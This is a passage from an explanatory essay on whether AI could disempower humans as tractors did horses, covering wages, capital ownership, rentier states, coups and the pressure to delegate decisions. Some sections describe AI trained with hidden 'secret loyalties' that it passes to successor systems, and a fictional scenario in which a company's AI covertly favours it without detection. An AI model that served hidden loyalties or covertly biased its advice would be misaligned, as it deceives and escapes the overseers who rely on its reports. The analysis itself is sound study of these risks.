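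Other tasks may stay human because they are hard to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's model to allow for physical work that needs far more compute than mental work. If it needs enough compute, people can keep doing it for a long time, and labour keeps a positive share of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) emphasises whether anyone can measure a task's result. Pay for measurable work falls towards the cost of the compute, while work that is hard to measure earns a premium until someone finds a way to measure it. Weeding between rows of crops gave horses similar temporary protection.

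### Where people stand in 2026

Software is one of the first kinds of work in which AI does a large share of the tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and software releases by only 30 percent. One likely reason is that someone still has to decide what to build, check it and release it. Horses kept a similar role after the railways came, carrying goods to and from the station.

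National figures show no collapse in demand for workers. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among graduates aged 25 and over, many of whom do the kind of desk work AI does best, the rate fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent.

Other figures are less reassuring. About a million people left the labour force over the year, more than the fall in the number of unemployed, so the lower unemployment rate does not mean that more people had jobs. The bureau's household survey shows slightly fewer people in work than a year before, though its survey of employers shows modest job growth. Average hourly pay rose 3.0 percent to $38.10 while prices rose about 3.7 percent, so pay bought slightly less (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).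 Economists disagreed about the report. One called it "awesomely strong" and argued that employers were running out of people to hire. None of these figures separates the effect of AI from other causes.

For now, people look more like the horses of the railway era than those of the tractor era, since AI does part of their work and employers still want them for the rest. But horses were in much the same position in 1915, when tractors could plough but not weed. The best reason to expect people to follow the tractor-era horses is the range of work AI can do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI could compete with people across nearly all mental work. American workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and a lasting fall in that share would be evidence that this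 is happening.

Total employment may be one of the last figures to change. For horses, the first sign was a fall in breeding. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar with people, as firms and workers stop investing in skills they think AI will supply. If so, training and the hiring of beginners would decline while most experienced workers still had their jobs.

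## What people have that horses did not

A working horse depended entirely on what its owner chose to spend on it. It owned no property, its owner decided whether it bred, and it could neither foresee its replacement by tractors nor do anything to prevent it. People differ from horses in all three respects. Even if AI did nearly all work for less than a person needs to live on, people might still have other ways to support themselves and defend their position.

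### Income without wages

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages but argues that they will still receive most income. Income goes either to workers or to owners of capital. If AI systems do all the work without wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They don't need to be skilled investors, because AI can invest for them.

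Davidson then supposes that AI systems do earn wages. People can quickly make more of these systems by building more compute, and they have a reason to as long as each system earns more than it costs to run. The growing supply would push AI wages down towards running costs and leave AI systems with little to save. AI systems would then be in much the same position as horses, earning only enough to cover their upkeep while others decide how many of them there are.

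If AI wages stayed well above running costs, governments could tax them at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. People would then receive over half of all income, even if all of it came from AI wages.

This argument is about humans as a group. Davidson agrees that it points strongly towards a concentration of economic power, since only a small fraction of people own enough capital to earn a substantial income from it. So the argument counts against the second stage of the horse argument, in which even the few lose power, but not against the first.

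### Who owns the capital

According to the economist Phil Trammell in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no stocks in 2022. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies.

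If capital earned all the income, incomes would become at least as unequal as wealth. The highest income Gini any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell expects the American Gini to go well past 0.75, because poorer people tend to own capital that gains little from automation. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots, chips or energy.

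In the past, this kind of inequality partly corrected itself. As rich people accumulated machines, each machine became less valuable without more workers to use it, and each worker became more valuable. That correction stops once machines no longer need workers. The people who save most and earn the best returns then own a growing share of the wealth, and Trammell thinks only a global and highly progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality.

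Rich investors earn better returns partly because they can buy into private companies. In a comment on Davidson's essay, one reader objected that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. That is now only partly true, because Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects index funds and workplace retirement plans to give many Americans a stake over time. OpenAI is still private and has again postponed its listing (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

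The public could buy Anthropic's shares only at a very late stage. The company was worth over $1.3 trillion on its first day of trading (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*), so earlier investors, founders and staff had already captured that growth. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), but the whole offering raised $81.3 billion, under a tenth of the company's value (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Small investors therefore got less than 2 percent of the company in the sale, though they can now buy more at the market price.

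The longer trend is towards private ownership, with private firms' share of US corporate capital rising from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. Trammell links this to the growing importance of assets that outsiders struggle to value, such as secret technology. AI could reverse the trend by making these assets easier to value. Rules that keep small investors from buying into private firms apply to AI systems at least as much as to people, so they widen the wealth gap between people without helping AI to own more.

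### Whether owners keep their share

Someone who owns a little of every listed company may still miss the most successful new companies, because nobody can buy a share of every start-up. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge argues that most of the growth in the Industrial Revolution went to newcomers. Aristocrats could in theory have sold or mortgaged their land and bought into railways and steel mills. But many industrialists began with a small loan for a single factory or mine and used its profits to expand, which left outsiders few chances to invest.

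Millidge thinks the newcomers could eventually include AI systems. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could set a rent that took nearly all of the tenant's surplus. But landlords did not know what a factory on the same land would earn, so industrialists kept much of the gain. Human investors may be equally bad at judging what an AI-run business will earn, and so leave AI systems with some profit to reinvest.

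Small losses of this kind add up. If existing owners kept 99 percent of their share of the economy in each round of growth and lost the rest to newcomers, their share would halve in about 69 rounds, or in fewer than seven if they kept 90 percent. Millidge guesses that existing owners today keep less than 50 percent, and notes that faster growth makes each round shorter.

But today's newcomers are people, so that guess is about how fast wealth moves between humans. Humans as a group would lose ground only if AI systems could keep money for themselves. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to allow this, since an owner can let an AI make money unsupervised and still collect the profits. Millidge partly agrees, seeing little direct economic incentive to build independent AI agents, but thinks they could arise by mistake, through malice, or as people slowly allow AI more autonomy. The difficulty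 of investing in the new winners is therefore a better reason to expect most people to lose out to a few people than to expect humans to lose out to AI.

Owners may also lose their influence while keeping their income. Shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone who has invested in hundreds of companies has little reason to watch any one of them. Millidge expects this gap in knowledge to widen when AI runs the companies. Jan Kulveit, replying to Davidson in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, compared such owners to the British monarch. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent.

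### Relying on the state

Kulveit also pointed out that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, however stable they seem to people in Britain or the United States. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, when everyone already relies on the state. Another commenter answered that people who can still earn a wage can recover if their savings are taken, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might starve. If nobody earned a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and one expropriation could ruin them for good.

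People without capital would also rely on the state for their income. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because redistribution deals with people's loss of economic power by making them depend on the state just when it has less reason to serve them. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and cooperative, but one that hands out wealth produced by AI has economic leverage over them instead. It could, for example, threaten to cut off its critics' income.

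Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suggest that this worry may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour it doesn't consider very valuable, especially the elderly. But most voters in those countries work or recently did, and can expect to draw a pension one day, so the payments are only weak evidence of what a government would do if hardly anyone worked.

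Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals for redistribution by how much control they would give people over the capital itself.

| Proposal | What people get | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever the owners choose to give | None |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | They vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the state owns | The state also acts for them as a shareholder |
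| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote as shareholders and collect dividends directly |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Ownership of particular machines | They can also shut those machines down |

Davidson proposes a version of universal basic capital. The state would tax AI and give everyone some of the money, but by law they would have to invest it and could spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not depend on redistribution every year. They would still need the state to protect their property, but a government might find it harder to confiscate shares that every voter owns than to let a cash payment fall behind prices.

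### Having children

American farmers shrank the horse population mainly by breeding fewer colts. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so no employer or AI company can reduce their numbers in the same way, however little it needs their work. That would change if somebody took the decision away from them. Governments have interfered with it before, as China's did for decades with its one-child policy.

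The human population could also fall through people's own choices. Births in many rich countries are already too low to keep the population steady without immigration, though no government there ordered it. If AI made land and energy too expensive for ordinary families, as Kulveit and colleagues fear it might, more people could decide they cannot afford children. Kulveit and colleagues also note the rise of AI romantic partners, which might reduce births further if they replaced human ones. Even if the population did not fall, people could still lose all their power.

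People's control over reproduction doesn't support their wages, either. Horse breeders responded quickly to falling prices, so the supply of horses fell with demand. Human births follow the demand for labour much less closely, and a child born today may live for 80 years or more. If that demand collapsed, the people would still be there and need an income. The companies that run AI systems, however, could copy them whenever another copy would pay for itself.

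### Foresight and resistance

People were arguing about what AI would do to jobs well before it had taken many of them. Unlike horses, people can save, vote, organise and strike while their work is still valuable.

Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment mostly leave out corrective feedback, in which harm provokes opposition and the opposition limits the harm. The paper examines an account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh. Jedlička says that in both, feedback only makes matters worse. For instance, a company that profits from AI might use the money to weaken regulation, and then profit even more. He thinks a realistic account needs corrective feedback too. In an account without it, society slides towards catastrophe while people look on.

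Jedlička's historical cases include the Luddites, English textile workers who attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which rioters destroyed threshing machines. A recent case is the American screenwriters' union's 2023 campaign for protection against the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the workers in earlier revolts. People may also mobilise against AI when employers cut jobs for some other reason, because the political reaction depends on what the public blames for the cuts.

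People can react to a technology before it arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. With AI, a widespread fear of losing control could instead lead people to prevent that loss. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI.

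There are signs of this in American politics. According to Tangermann, politicians who campaigned against data centres will take control of Congress early in 2027. Voters may object to a data centre's noise or its effect on electricity bills rather than to AI itself, but fewer data centres would still mean less compute.

Jedlička's cases are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the Luddite and Swing revolts were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. Resistance can also fail when the people resisting start out with power. One commenter on Davidson's essay objected to its comparison with the British monarchy, arguing that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Both examples support Jedlička's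 expectation of conflict.

People's means of resistance may also weaken as AI improves. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once AI can do the same work. Revolt has historically been the last resort, and some revolts have succeeded because soldiers and police refused to act against their own people. A government with automated forces would not depend on soldiers and police to obey, and AI surveillance could help it predict unrest and stop it early. Jedlička mentions this argument but doesn't explain how a movement would overcome such a government.

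Competition between states makes resistance harder still. A country that keeps people in charge of its defence and economy may fall behind rivals that hand more over to AI, so even a government that sympathises with the protesters has a reason to do the same. Jedlička replies that countries will take different paths. For example, the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, so it may be better able to absorb job losses. Such differences make a single worldwide outcome less likely, but they don't remove the pressure to keep up with rivals.

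People would not all be on the same side. Jedlička expects those who depend on the AI industry for their living, from its owners to the workers who maintain its infrastructure, to defend it as a bloc. They could plan and organise as well as everyone else, and would probably have more money.

People can bargain most effectively while employers still need their work, but many will feel little reason to do so until they have lost their jobs. The kill switches in Trammell and Ho's ranking are meant to substitute for the strike by letting citizens switch off machines much as workers withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly. Somebody would also have to install the switches while ordinary people still had enough influence to insist on them.

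### Who is protected

Property protects its owners roughly in proportion to how much they own. If all capital earned the same return after AI took over work, the present ranking of rich and poor would stay the same. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes an essay by the blogger L Rudolf L, who imagines a future in which people matter only because of what they or someone close to them did before AGI, for example because an uncle worked at OpenAI.

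Control over reproduction protects rich and poor alike, but only against one part of what happened to horses, which is that somebody else decided there should be fewer of them. Everyone can also resist collectively. This matters most to people who own nothing, but it is the protection that AI is most likely to weaken. Universal basic capital would give everyone the protection that owners already have, but people would probably have to win it while their work was still needed and refusing to work still gave them leverage.

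## How most people could lose power to a few

The first stage of the horse argument assumes that people have power largely because others need them. Employers need their work, governments need more than their work, and each need gives ordinary people some influence over those who govern them.

### What governments need from people

Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly (1990) in arguing that states became more inclusive because they depended on their citizens. A state that wanted a motivated army and a productive workforce had good reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think the need to educate people and give them legal rights also helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

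Elections are the most visible way for citizens to control a government, but the government's dependence on people to do its work may matter more. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and they can refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government.

| What the state needs | What people can do with it | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Bargain for services and representation | AI companies' profits supply the revenue |
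| Soldiers and police | Refuse orders, or let a government fall | Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance do their work |
| Officials | Question instructions and use their own judgement | AI systems draft and apply the rules |
| Voluntary compliance | Make an unpopular law too costly to enforce | Surveillance makes enforcement cheaper |

These needs could weaken at different times. A government funded by AI profits but still reliant on human soldiers would have to keep the soldiers content, along with the part of the population they came from. Everyone else would have less to bargain with.

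In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) gives the example of Japan's samurai, who lost their place in society this way. They were superb swordsmen, but after the Meiji Restoration of 1868 they were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. The state still needed human soldiers to replace the samurai, but a state with autonomous weapons might not need any.

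### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) named this argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They predict that states and companies "will lose their incentives to invest in people" when they adopt AI that can replace human labour.

They think powerful organisations look after people partly because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and partly because people can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. States pay for schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies gave their staff free meals and did their laundry because rivals wanted to hire the same people. If AI brought in the money instead, such spending would no longer pay for itself.

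Drago and Laine use the example of teachers to answer the objection that people will always want humans to do some jobs. Most parents may well still prefer a human teacher, but a state that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to fund schools.

The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that gets its money from oil or minerals has little need to develop a population it can tax. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil states still need people to run the government and the army, and have a reason to build up other industries because the oil may run out.

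Carvalho draws a similar conclusion from the history of the welfare state. Industrialisation disrupted people's lives so badly that socialist revolution became a real threat, and governments in advanced economies introduced pensions, unemployment insurance and public education to prevent it. Carvalho argues that elites who no longer depended on workers would have an incentive to undo such reforms. He is exploring an extreme possibility, though, and does not present it as the most likely outcome.

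The loss of tax revenue removes only one of Drago and Laine's two reasons for looking after people. A government that got no money from its voters could still have to please them to stay in office. For the intelligence curse to take hold in a democracy, votes would also have to lose much of their influence over the government.

### Evidence from oil states

*Rentier states* are the closest existing test. They get much of their revenue from rents, such as the profits on oil exports, rather than from taxes on their people. Producing oil takes few workers, so most of the population contributes little to the state's income.

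Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to compare each state's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its oil exports five years earlier as a share of the economy. After allowing for income, the earlier level of democracy and several other factors, he estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Farming employs many more people for the same value of exports, so this contrast fits the idea that being needed gives people power.

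Ross also tested whether taxation explained the effect of oil. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on people, companies and goods were more democratic. But accounting for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent, so most of it must have had other causes. His measure also combines taxes on company profits with taxes on individuals, so it can't distinguish a state funded by taxes on workers from one funded by taxes on AI companies.

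A more basic problem with the study is that oil states may differ from other states in ways Ross did not measure, such as their history. One way to deal with this is to compare each country only with itself over time. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, neither oil nor other minerals had a statistically significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, centred their case against the resource curse on this problem. They collected data going back to 1800 and plotted democracy against resource income for 53 countries that relied on resources. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of them and to rise in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. When they analysed 163 countries statistically, allowing for lasting differences between them, higher oil income went with slightly more democracy, if anything.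 They concluded that there was no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that the curse began only around 1980. In 1949, four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person a year, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

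The timing fits. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries had no comparison group. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other states became much more democratic.

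The estimated effect is modest and depends on the date chosen for the change. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. They think such models understate the effect, because other studies find that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies.

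Later work mostly supports this narrower claim. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil generally went with less democracy, though the link varied with region and institutions. Ross (2015) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian regimes last. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014, and found apparent evidence of a resource curse when they did not account for pre-existing democratic institutions. Schmoll and Swenson write in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that there is still no consensus that oil harms democracy in general.

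Oil states are therefore better evidence that rulers who don't need taxpayers can keep power than that democracies decay once they stop needing taxpayers. Who receives the money also seems to matter. AI profits go first to companies. Before the 1970s oil profits did too, and oil had no clear effect on democracy in that period. But most of those oil companies were drilling in foreign countries, while an American AI company can lobby its own government and fund its politicians, so the comparison is only mildly reassuring for Americans.

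People who bring in little revenue can still have leverage if their rulers fear them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had a single autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that the threat of revolt pushed several Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

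### Norway and the vote

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Oil supplies about 30 percent of the state's revenue, yet Norway is one of the world's richest and most democratic countries. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the oil money, was worth over $300,000 per person when Drago and Laine wrote. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who notes that Norway already had a stable democracy, an honest bureaucracy, working courts and a critical press before it found oil.

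The most obvious objection to the first stage is that the law protects people's votes whether or not anyone needs their work. Norway supports this objection. Ross found no visible harm to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. The United States and other rich democracies also had elections and courts long before AI.

Norway shows that a democracy can survive while relying less on its taxpayers. But the Norwegian state still needed its people. Most of its revenue still came from sources other than oil, and people still staffed its army and ministries. No country has yet stopped relying on its taxpayers, soldiers and officials at the same time.

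Guyana is a newer and less secure democracy. ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015, and oil now supplies over 37 percent of government revenue. In 2020 the ruling party lost an election and refused for five months to give up power. But *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026), which draws on interviews with politicians, diplomats and other experts, concludes that oil did not cause the crisis. It attributes the crisis to deep ethnic divisions, a winner-take-all political system and party leaders' weak commitment to democracy, all of which existed before the oil was found. If this is right, the state of a country's institutions may matter more than where its government gets its money.

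Voters could also lose influence even if elections continued. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians relying on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens might find the results too complex to understand or criticise. 80,000 Hours adds that AI could change society so quickly that elections every few years would have little influence on it. In either case, voters could still remove a government, unlike most people in rentier autocracies, but they would have less control over what the next one did.

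### Drift and seizure

Power could pass to a few people through drift, which nobody plans, or through deliberate seizure. In drift, companies replace workers to save money, governments come to rely on AI companies for revenue, and ordinary people gradually lose their leverage. In a seizure, a person or small group uses AI to take control of a government or another powerful institution.

The horse analogy fits drift. Farmers bought tractors to farm more cheaply, and none of them needed a plan to get rid of the country's horses. The analogy has no counterpart to seizure, because horses had no political or military power for anyone to take.

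Seizure could also come much earlier than drift. Drift requires AI to replace a large share of workers and taxpayers, but a group plotting a coup might need AI only in the armed forces or a few key institutions, so it could succeed while most people still had jobs. Falling wages or employment might give some warning of drift, but would give little warning of a coup.

Large undertakings have always needed many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Leaders of such undertakings have to persuade their workers that the work is at least acceptable, but a leader with an AI workforce might not have to persuade anyone.

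Forethought, a research group, examined this danger in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. 80,000 Hours describes three ways in which someone could gain control of enough military AI to attempt one:

- Developers could train the AI to obey a head of state or another official instead of the law.
- Someone could give it a *secret loyalty*, so that it seemed to behave normally while serving a particular person or company. It might then pass the loyalty on to later AI systems that it helped to build.
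- A country or company with much better hacking skills could break into many military systems at once.

A small force might be enough to take over a country. A few battalions have sometimes done so by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

There are good reasons to doubt this would be easy. Mature democracies almost never have coups, and an army has strong reasons to test its weapons for hidden loyalties, although competition with other countries could make it rush the testing. Taking over one government would also leave the others in place, and 80,000 Hours accepts that whoever did it might still be far from controlling all the important decisions in the world.

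Drift and seizure can also reinforce each other, as in a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours. A company called Apex AI takes the lead in AI research, and the US government brings all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes. When the president proposes blocking an Apex merger, the council's AI models predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails. Apex's systems have been quietly favouring the company, but nobody with a weaker model can detect it. By 2035, Apex's executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to. The government came to depend on AI companies through drift, and Apex then deliberately exploited that dependence.

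### Why obedient AI can make this worse

AI that is aligned with its operators would make it less likely that the few lose control to their own systems in the second stage. But it could worsen the first stage, in which most people lose power to those few.

One of the main limits on rulers is that people can disobey their orders, as when a soldier refuses to fire on a crowd or an official will not falsify a vote count. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if a government could control them, would not build up their own power bases, take bribes or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Rulers therefore have a reason to prefer AI officials even when the AI does the job no better than people. Unreliable AI might deter a would-be dictator, who could not be sure that AI-controlled weapons would obey. Carvalho argues that it matters whether people control AI and also who controls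 those people.

One response is to build AI that puts the law above its operators' orders, and to require several people to authorise any serious use of force. Such an AI could refuse an illegal order, as a soldier can. But someone would still have to decide what the law requires, and a ruler who controlled the courts or the AI's training could change that decision. An AI that can refuse its operators is also harder to correct if its judgement is bad.

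### Who controls AI now

A few companies own most of the hardware. According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

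The companies that own AI hardware are often not the ones that use it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google uses its chips for its cloud customers and other products as well as its AI laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

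These figures show that a few companies could restrict the supply of AI, but they don't measure political power. None of these companies commands an army or a court, and governments can tax, regulate or take over data centres on their territory. The companies could gain power over governments if governments and other businesses came to depend on AI. Carvalho suggests that AI companies could then cut off a country's access, which would be the equivalent of a national strike. The companies would then have the leverage that workers once had from being needed.

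Revenue figures show little sign so far that governments have reached that point. No company earns as much as 1 percent of world output, according to 80,000 Hours. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on all companies supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country, whereas oil supplies about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies approached the share of revenue that oil supplies in rentier states, the curse would be taking hold.

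*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, might spread power more widely. They make it harder for one company to charge what it likes or to cut off its critics, and they give ordinary people and small businesses abilities that once required a large staff. But running them on a large scale still takes a lot of compute, and the same five companies own most of it.

Even if compute were cheap and plentiful, open models would not make people needed again, because any employer or government that wanted to manage with fewer people could use cheap AI too. Carvalho predicts that a few AI companies will dominate and that elites will stop depending on workers, and he points out that only the first prediction depends on how well those companies can keep out competitors.

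### Power before AI

Power was very unequal long before AI, so it is unclear how much most people have left to lose. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Even in a democracy, a majority who wanted a particular data centre shut down could not be sure of succeeding, let alone quickly.

Most people have some power. More than two billion live in electoral democracies, where a large and determined majority can usually get a law passed. No country produces more than a quarter of the world's output. People without a vote still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their rulers depend on them to some extent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the worst regimes in history relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. A ruler who could run an economy and an army with AI would not depend on people in this way.

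## Whether the few would lose power too

A ruler who no longer needs workers, soldiers or officials still has one kind of work left, which is deciding what AI should do. In the second stage of the horse argument, AI takes over that work as well. The argument needs three premises:

1. Companies and states that leave more decisions to AI outgrow those that leave fewer.
2. Institutions run by AI come to serve their own growth instead of the people in charge of them.
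3. The few cannot agree to stop.

Most of this reasoning comes from Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson disputes it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, and several of the people he criticised replied in the comments.

### Delegation and growth

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, explained the pressure to delegate in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects that once machines do a job better, putting a human in an important role will look like letting a child perform surgery on Take Your Kid to Work Day. Even people who would prefer to keep humans in charge would think it irresponsible. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that businesses would redesign offices and factories around AI, so a person in the process would slow it down and introduce errors that AI would then have to correct.

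The argument was mainly about employees, but it also applies to boards and cabinets. If AI can work through a decision in seconds, directors who take a week will act long after rivals who let AI decide.

Suppose two blocs of countries start with equal output. One delegates as much as it can to AI and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows by 5 percent.

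| Years | Cautious bloc's output | Delegating bloc's output | Cautious bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 163 | 259 | 39% |
| 20 | 265 | 673 | 28% |
| 40 | 704 | 4,526 | 13% |

After 20 years the cautious bloc is more than two and a half times as rich as it was, but it produces only 28 percent of total output. That is relative disempowerment, and it could become something worse if the delegating bloc used its lead to build a stronger army.

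The result depends on the gap in growth being permanent. If the cautious bloc grew by 5 percent for only two years while it tested its AI, and then delegated as much as its rival, its share would settle at 48 percent. A short period of caution would therefore reduce a bloc's share only slightly, even in a competitive world.

It is less clear that the delegating bloc's leaders have lost anything. If their AI is aligned to them, power has moved from one group of people to another, and the leaders have far more resources than before and can still choose how to use them.

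These leaders could take decisions back from AI at any time, but they would then grow more slowly and lose ground to anyone who kept delegating to AI. This new constraint comes from other people's behaviour, not from the leaders' own AI. They would lose power to AI only if it did not really serve them, or if rivalry pushed them into an arrangement under which it eventually stopped serving them.

### Davidson's objection

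Davidson finds it hard to see how "Trump, Xi and lab CEOs" would lose their power if their AI were aligned. He expects a few countries, mainly the United States and China, and a few companies to lead in AI, with dozens of people controlling them. Because governments can also regulate the companies, even fewer parties would have to agree on anything.

If developers know how to align AI, the few people in power could each have a truthful assistant, far more capable than any person, that warns them when a policy is heading for disaster. Any loss of power would also be gradual, so people could study it as it developed and respond with better AI than they have today. Davidson thinks three strong forces would counter the pressure to compete: aligned AI, the formal powers of office, and human wealth.

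The leaders would also face the same choice again and again, which Davidson compares to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Suppose two leaders decide every year whether to race ahead with AI or hold back. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, that leader gets 5 points and the other gets none.

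In a single year, racing always pays more. But suppose that once either leader cheats, both race for ever. The cheat gets 5 points once and 1 point a year after that, instead of 3 points every year. If a leader values each year δ times as much as the year before, holding back pays as long as:

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

So the deal lasts unless a leader cares less than half as much about next year as about this one. If cheating stays hidden for k years, the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1/2. A leader with a δ of 0.9 would keep to the deal if the other side needed six years to notice cheating, but not if it needed seven.

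The deal also fails if cheating once gives a permanent lead, because the other side can no longer punish the cheater. Davidson's comparison therefore works much better for a slow contest in which each side can roughly see what the other is doing than for a race that one side could win outright.

Davidson suggests that leaders who fail to agree could sit out the competition in a bunker, or as computer copies of their brains, and later take control of whatever their AI had won for them.

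Davidson also rejects the idea that handing decisions to AI is a loss in itself. He says people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. This is close to Duvenaud's child surgeon, but Davidson and Duvenaud draw opposite conclusions. Davidson cares whether the decisions are good for people, or are what people would have wanted. Someone who worries about power also cares whether people could still make AI do something else, since people could live well without being in charge, as a child with excellent parents does.

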